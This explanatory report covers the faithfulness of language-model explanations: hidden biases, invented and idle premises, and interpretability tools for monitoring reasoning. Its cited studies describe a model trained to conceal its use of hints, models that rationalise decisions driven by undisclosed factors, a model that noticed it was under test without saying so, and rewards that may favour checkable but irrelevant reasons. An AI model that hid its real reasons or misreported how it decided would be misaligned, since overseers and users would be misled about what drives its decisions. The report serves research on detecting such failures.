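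*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* tested this on three model families and found a pattern in the activations at the end of each answer option that reflected how correct the model took that option to be. Strengthening the pattern for one option made the model write a chain of thought supporting that option. This is stronger evidence than a probe's prediction because the change came before the reasoning and produced it. It shows that an internal preference for an answer can generate reasons, but not how often this happens without steering. The effect was weaker on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

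Petrova and Burden describe a less artificial case in *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*. Models prompted to maximise profit sometimes recommended harmful products. The decision depended on a middle-layer pattern associated with the model's persona, while the written reasoning expressed the values given in the prompt.

#### How a model decides to add a citation

van Dort and Heuss used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. It tended to cite the first document but not the second. The researchers copied activations between the runs, one location at a time, and measured how strongly the model preferred to start a citation with an opening bracket instead of ending the sentence:

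**Score = (preference after patching − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)**

For patches to the run with the irrelevant document, a score of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and a score of 1 means they fully restored the tendency to cite.

One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activations at that word between the runs could turn the citation on or off. These activations apparently encoded the fact that the same name had appeared in the document. Many other parts of the model also contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single part typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

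The researchers then strengthened or weakened the parts they had identified. Multiplying the output of these parts by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and multiplying it by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. In a harder test with several documents, strengthening the parts raised the share of responses that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

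These interventions show that the identified parts influence whether the model cites a document, and that researchers can change the citation with almost no change to the answer. They don't show that the model answered from memory. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the processes behind answering and citing may overlap. Strengthening the tendency to cite also doesn't make citations more faithful, since it can add a citation whether or not the model used the document.

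#### A model trained to hide its use of hints

Researchers can study concealment more directly by training a model to conceal something, because they then know there is something to find. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never referred to a hint.

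They used a *transcoder*, a tool that approximates a model's internal computation using simpler components, to look for traces of this training. Because the tool came from the original Gemma model, the places where it failed to reproduce the new model's activity pointed to computation that the training had added. Most of this computation was in layers 20 to 23. Two components were active on every prompt tested but never in the original model.

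The errors followed almost the same pattern whether the hint was right or wrong (correlation 0.971), which Singhal and Kumar take as proof of a general mechanism for concealment. But they also found that the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from training, and that the tool could not separate the use of hints from harmless changes in format. Those changes would be present with both right and wrong hints, so they could account for much of the correlation. The two components are candidates for a hiding mechanism. To test this, the researchers would need to switch them off and see whether the model stopped using hints or started mentioning them.

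The tools can also give a false account of the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. A transcoder could describe a calculation with several dependent steps as a sum of separate one-step calculations. The description predicted the right outputs but misrepresented how the model reached them, a problem researchers also face with a model's own explanations. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) adds that fully tracing a long chain of thought requires a great deal of computing.

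### Putting internal activity into words

Most of these experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters, and it isn't clear how well the results carry over to much larger models. Outsiders generally can't record the activations of the strongest commercial models, so much of that work depends on the companies that build them.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes this kind of monitoring. The team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within 18 months, partly because written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is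 harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic does not yet consider methods that read activations reliable enough to be the main line of defense. But these methods can already help find problems that a monitor reading only the text might miss.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look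 for, as they do with an ordinary probe. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

The descriptions are also explanations written by a language model, and they can fail in the same two ways as other explanations. A description might mention something that isn't in the activations, because the training does not directly reward faithfulness. It might also correctly report something in the activations that had no effect on the answer. If a description of a loan refusal mentioned the postcode, researchers would still have to change the postcode, or the activations that represent it, to find out whether it affected the refusal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the findings of their audit with independent methods, including varying the prompt.

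## What each failure means for people who rely on explanations

People read explanations for different purposes, and a faulty reason can make an explanation useless for one purpose while barely affecting another. In the loan case, an officer may want to know whether refusal is the right decision. A broker may want to predict how the model will treat the next applicant. A regulator may be looking for discrimination, and an auditor may need a record of why the bank refused.

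| Use | True but irrelevant premise | Invented premise |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the answer is right | Can still support the answer as an argument | Gives no support, though the answer may be right for other reasons |
| Predicting another case | Misleads, because changing the premise won't change the answer | Helps if the model used it and the reader knows it is an error; otherwise misleads |
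| Finding a hidden bias | Draws attention to facts that check out | Exposes an error that may be worth investigating |
| Keeping a record for audit | Passes later fact checks but gives the wrong cause | Fails a later fact check, if someone kept the source |

### Judging whether the answer is right

An argument can be good even if the model never relied on it. If three missed payments justify a refusal, they justify it whatever led the model to refuse. Barez and colleagues discuss a case in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook knowledge. The doctor can still use the textbook argument to check the diagnosis, but Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations may also lead doctors to trust the model too much and mask systematic errors.

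An invented premise can't help in this way. Once a doctor learns that the intensive-care patient's average blood pressure was 79.1, not 56.2, the argument from low pressure fails, and only the other evidence can support the prediction.

All of this assumes a reader who can assess the argument. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who mostly could not. They gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

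| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and a separate argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

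Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures only partly support this. People who saw the chain of thought accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw the answer alone. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, but overall they judged no more answers correctly than people who saw the chain of thought. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of seven percentage points.

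DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered, so the arguments can't have influenced the answers. In 83.0% of cases, participants nevertheless said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's own chain of thought.

Evidence that fails a grounding check can also increase people's trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate the answers. Some answers had relevant citations, some had citations taken at random from other people's questions, and some had none. Participants trusted answers with random citations more than answers without citations, but less than answers with relevant ones.

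People didn't check most of the citations. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) hovered over at least one to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.77%). Even then, they may not have read the page. Those who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Comparing responses seems to help people judge explanations. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, showed 99 people news headlines suggested by a model, some with explanations that the model had deliberately falsified. When people rated each response on its own, they trusted the false explanations about as much as the others. People ranked the false explanations lower only when they saw several responses side by side, which users rarely do.

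None of these three experiments compares a true but irrelevant premise with an invented premise that the model used, so they can't show which misleads people more.

### Predicting what the model will do in another case

A broker who believes missed payments caused the refusal will expect the model to approve a similar applicant with a clean record. If the postcode was the real cause, that prediction will fail. But if the broker knows the model refused because it misread the applicant's job status, they can predict that a clearer file will lead to approval.

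*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much explanations help with such predictions. Other models see an answer to one case and predict the answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is:

**Normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)**

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it closes 9 of the 30 percentage points remaining to 100%, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. So explanations carry information about behavior, but even the largest gain left nearly two-thirds of the gap.

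Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes this as a sign that models have knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence of such knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted its own behavior only as well as the other model did. The results may not conflict, since one test used free-form explanations from many models and the other used yes-or-no predictions from two.

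### Finding a hidden bias

True but irrelevant premises are most harmful when someone is looking for a cause that the model left out. If a decision depended on the applicant's postcode, but the model cites real missed payments and never mentions the postcode, a chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to flag. Human readers can't reliably tell which stated reasons had no effect on the decision either.

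In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning of two models on simple mathematics problems. For each of 50 sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers had determined the answer by deleting each earlier sentence and letting the model write the later one again. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

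In one problem, James runs 60-meter sprints, and the model writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gives the distance made no difference, perhaps because the distance was still in the problem, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed what the model wrote next. Most readers would probably trace the model's statement to the sentence that gives the distance.

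The test may make human readers look worse than they are, because it counts any change in the meaning of the next sentence as influence, even if the deletion only altered the order in which the model says things. Levy and colleagues also tested influence on later sentences, not on final answers.

An invented premise at least gives investigators an error to explain. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for unexpected behavior in real conversations, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model said the call returned 2 to 9.

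The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on what the names suggested. The investigators found this cause by following up on a false statement that anyone could check.

True but irrelevant reasons don't always hide prejudice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examined which changes to a person's profile made explanations misleading when models predicted people's incomes. Changing the person's education raised the rate of highly misleading explanations by about 40%, and changing their occupation raised it by about 25%. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The models may have struggled to describe how they weighed the most relevant facts.

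US employment law distinguishes the same two failures in employers' explanations. In *Manzer v. Diamond Shamrock Chemicals Company* (1994), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of a 55-year-old comptroller whose employer replaced him with a 33-year-old. The company said it had fired Manzer for being "obnoxious and unreliable". The court held that an employee can challenge such a reason by showing that it had no basis in fact, that it did not actually motivate the dismissal, or that it was insufficient to motivate it. If the reason is factually false, a jury may infer discrimination from that and the basic facts of the case. But an employee who accepts the facts and denies that they were the motive needs additional evidence of discrimination. Manzer had none, and he lost. Employees usually show that a reason was insufficient by pointing to colleagues who behaved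 the same way and kept their jobs. This is about as close as a court can get to counterfactual ablation, which a bank can run directly by changing the postcode in the file.

### Keeping a record for audit

An auditor may read an explanation months after the decision. If the bank kept a copy of the court register, the auditor can show that the model invented a judgment. Checking the records will also confirm the missed payments, whether or not they affected the decision. To test their influence, the auditor has to rerun the decision with the exact prompt, any retrieved documents, the settings and the same version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the auditor can no longer run this test, but can still check whether the premise was true.

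Scoring the quality of the reasoning doesn't solve this problem. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews tools for judging medical reasoning, including R-IDEA, which scores how well a clinical note documents the reasoning, and MedR-Bench, which compares a model's reasoning with reference reasoning from published cases. Neither tests whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

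Jiang et al. found only one clinical study that removed evidence to test what caused a model's answers, and it used multiple-choice questions. Their search was not exhaustive, and Matton et al. and Afolabi et al. ran similar tests on medical questions. Still, a hospital that relied on existing scoring tools would learn very little about what caused a model's recommendations.

### What researchers assume about the chain of thought

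Barez and colleagues set out four requirements for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the answer. A step fails if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer the same.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on something else, such as a hint.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning discloses every critical cause.
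- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

A true but irrelevant premise fails the causal relevance requirement, and an unstated cause fails completeness. None of the four requirements specifically covers invented premises. Soundness comes closest, but Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly necessary for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. They also call the four requirements jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. The model that refused an applicant it wrongly believed to be unemployed could meet every requirement except soundness.

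They also say what a reader can still take from a chain of thought after each of three failures:

| Failure | Example | What the reader can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | The model follows a hint and gives other reasons | Nothing about how it decided; the text is "actively misleading" |
| Correcting an error silently | The model calculates a triangle's side as 16, then uses the right value, 13 | The answer, but not the stated route to it |
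| Taking a hidden shortcut | Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by using remembered patterns, but describes carrying digits | A partial account, once other tests have validated it |

The first row is about how the model makes its decision. A reader could still assess the reasons as an argument, as in the doctor and textbook example.

Barez and colleagues studied how often researchers rely on the chain of thought to show how a model works. They collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 that mention the technique in their abstracts, and used GPT-4o to sort them by how much their claims depended on it. In 18.6% of the papers, a method depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual process, for example because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading it. In another 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment depended on this, bringing the total to 21.7%. The combined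 share was 40% in medical AI (14 of 35 papers), 38% in autonomous systems (14 of 37) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13).

The overall figure may be too high. A person classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels and disagreed with ten that GPT-4o had put in the top two levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o had put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, so nearly half of those labels were wrong by the human's standard. The true share could then be closer to 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. Barez and colleagues checked the three high-stakes fields more thoroughly, but those percentages come from few papers.

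### What a perfect fact check would leave behind

Some made-up numbers show how little a fact check can reveal about causes. Suppose a bank collects 100 explanations, each with one premise:

| | Model used it | Model did not use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True premise | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Invented premise | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A perfect grounding check removes all 15 invented premises. The share of unused premises barely changes, from 30% (30 of 100) to 29% (25 of 85). The remaining premises are all true, but a reader is almost as likely as before to be wrong about what affected the answer.

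Testing only for influence, in turn, fails to remove invented premises that the model used. A perfect ablation test would remove the 30 unused premises and leave 70, of which 10 are invented, so the invented share would fall only from 15% to 14%. The bank needs both tests to isolate the 60 premises that are true and used.

The result depends on how often the model uses the premises it invents. If it had used only one of the 15 invented premises, the grounding check would have cut the share of unused premises from 39% to 29%. A bank would have to measure how often its own model uses invented premises before assuming that a fact check does or doesn't remove unused reasons.

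### Rewarding reasons that check out

If developers reward a model only for stating facts that a checker can confirm, they will probably encourage true but irrelevant premises. This is an inference, not an experimental result. In the made-up example, such a reward treats the 25 unused true premises the same as the 60 used ones. It penalizes the 15 inventions, but the model can avoid the penalty either by reading the file correctly or by citing a true fact it didn't use. If it always cited unused facts instead of inventing premises, every premise would be true and the unused share would rise from 30% to 40%.

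The reward could also discourage candor. A statement such as "the postcode counted against this applicant" describes the model's own decision, so a checker can't confirm it from the file, and the model would earn nothing for disclosing it.

Some training methods already reward checkable facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes one that splits the reasoning into sentences, rewards each sentence that the available evidence supports, and adds a reward for a correct answer. *FaithRL* (2026) argues that rewarding factual accuracy can produce chains of correct but irrelevant statements. This is the closest support for the inference that such rewards encourage true but irrelevant premises, although "irrelevant" there means logically unrelated to the answer, not without causal effect on it.

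Better text scoring wouldn't fix this because, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, a system that scores reasoning from the text alone can't distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from a rationalisation. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't help much either. It left search agents' citations about as easy to move as before, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title.

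A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a reward for factual accuracy and one without, then use ablation to compare how many of the true premises in their explanations have no effect on their answers.

Developers could instead reward models for stating premises that influence their answers. *CRoS* (2026) reports that a reward for causality improved accuracy and the faithfulness of reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured results of prompt edits, and the models became better at predicting whether a new edit would change their behavior, even in hint tests they had not trained on.

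Training models to write better explanations was less successful. A 397-billion-parameter model's accuracy at attributing its answers to a hint rose from 59% to 68%, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. In other cases, the new explanations helped weak models predict behavior but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A reward for influence alone would have the opposite flaw, since it would favor an explanation that cites the invented unemployment as long as that premise led to the refusal. Developers would need to reward both truth and influence.

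### An order of checks and what it costs

It makes sense to check the facts first. This is cheap, and it determines the next experiment, because researchers can delete a true premise from the prompt but have to correct an invented one. Suppose an explanation cites *m* true premises and *k* invented ones, there are *s* suspected unstated causes, and the bank collects *n* responses to each version:

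| Step | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Compare each premise with its source | 0 |
| 2. Repeat the original prompt to see how much the answer varies | *n* |
| 3. Remove each true premise in turn | *m* × *n* |
| 4. If none matters alone, remove them together | *n* |
| 5. Change each suspected cause, such as the postcode | *s* × *n* |
| 6. Continue the reasoning with and without each invented premise corrected | 2*k* × *n* |

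With two true premises, one invented premise, one suspected cause and 30 responses to each version, the total is 30 + 60 + 30 + 30 + 60 = 210 runs.

Few readers need every step. An officer who only wants to know whether refusal is right can stop after step 1 and weigh whatever evidence is left. A broker who wants to predict the next case also needs steps 2 to 4, and step 6 if the model invented something. A regulator who already suspects that the postcode affected the decision can start with steps 2 and 5, which don't depend on the explanation.

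Thirty responses are enough to detect large effects, such as the fall from 26 mistakes to 1 in the randomNum case, but may not be enough to detect smaller ones. If a model refuses about half the time, chance alone can easily produce a 20-percentage-point difference between two sets of 30.

Reading the model's activations cannot yet replace these runs. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change another model's behavior. Three tools that interpret activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never linked them causally. For edits that did change the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the link only 0.6% of the time. The tools might still help where no edit to the prompt can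 isolate the cause, such as when a model may have suspected it was being tested.

An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues typically tried 5 to 15 edits with 30 responses each, and cost about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator. A cheaper investigator could do the job for less than a tenth of that. $2 is a small price for settling one disputed loan, but a bank that makes a million decisions a year would pay up to $2 million to investigate them all.

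The bank could instead test a random sample. A sample of 300 would cost $300 to $600 and, if 30% of explanations cite idle reasons, would estimate that share to within about five percentage points. An applicant outside the sample who wants to know why the model refused them would still need a separate test.
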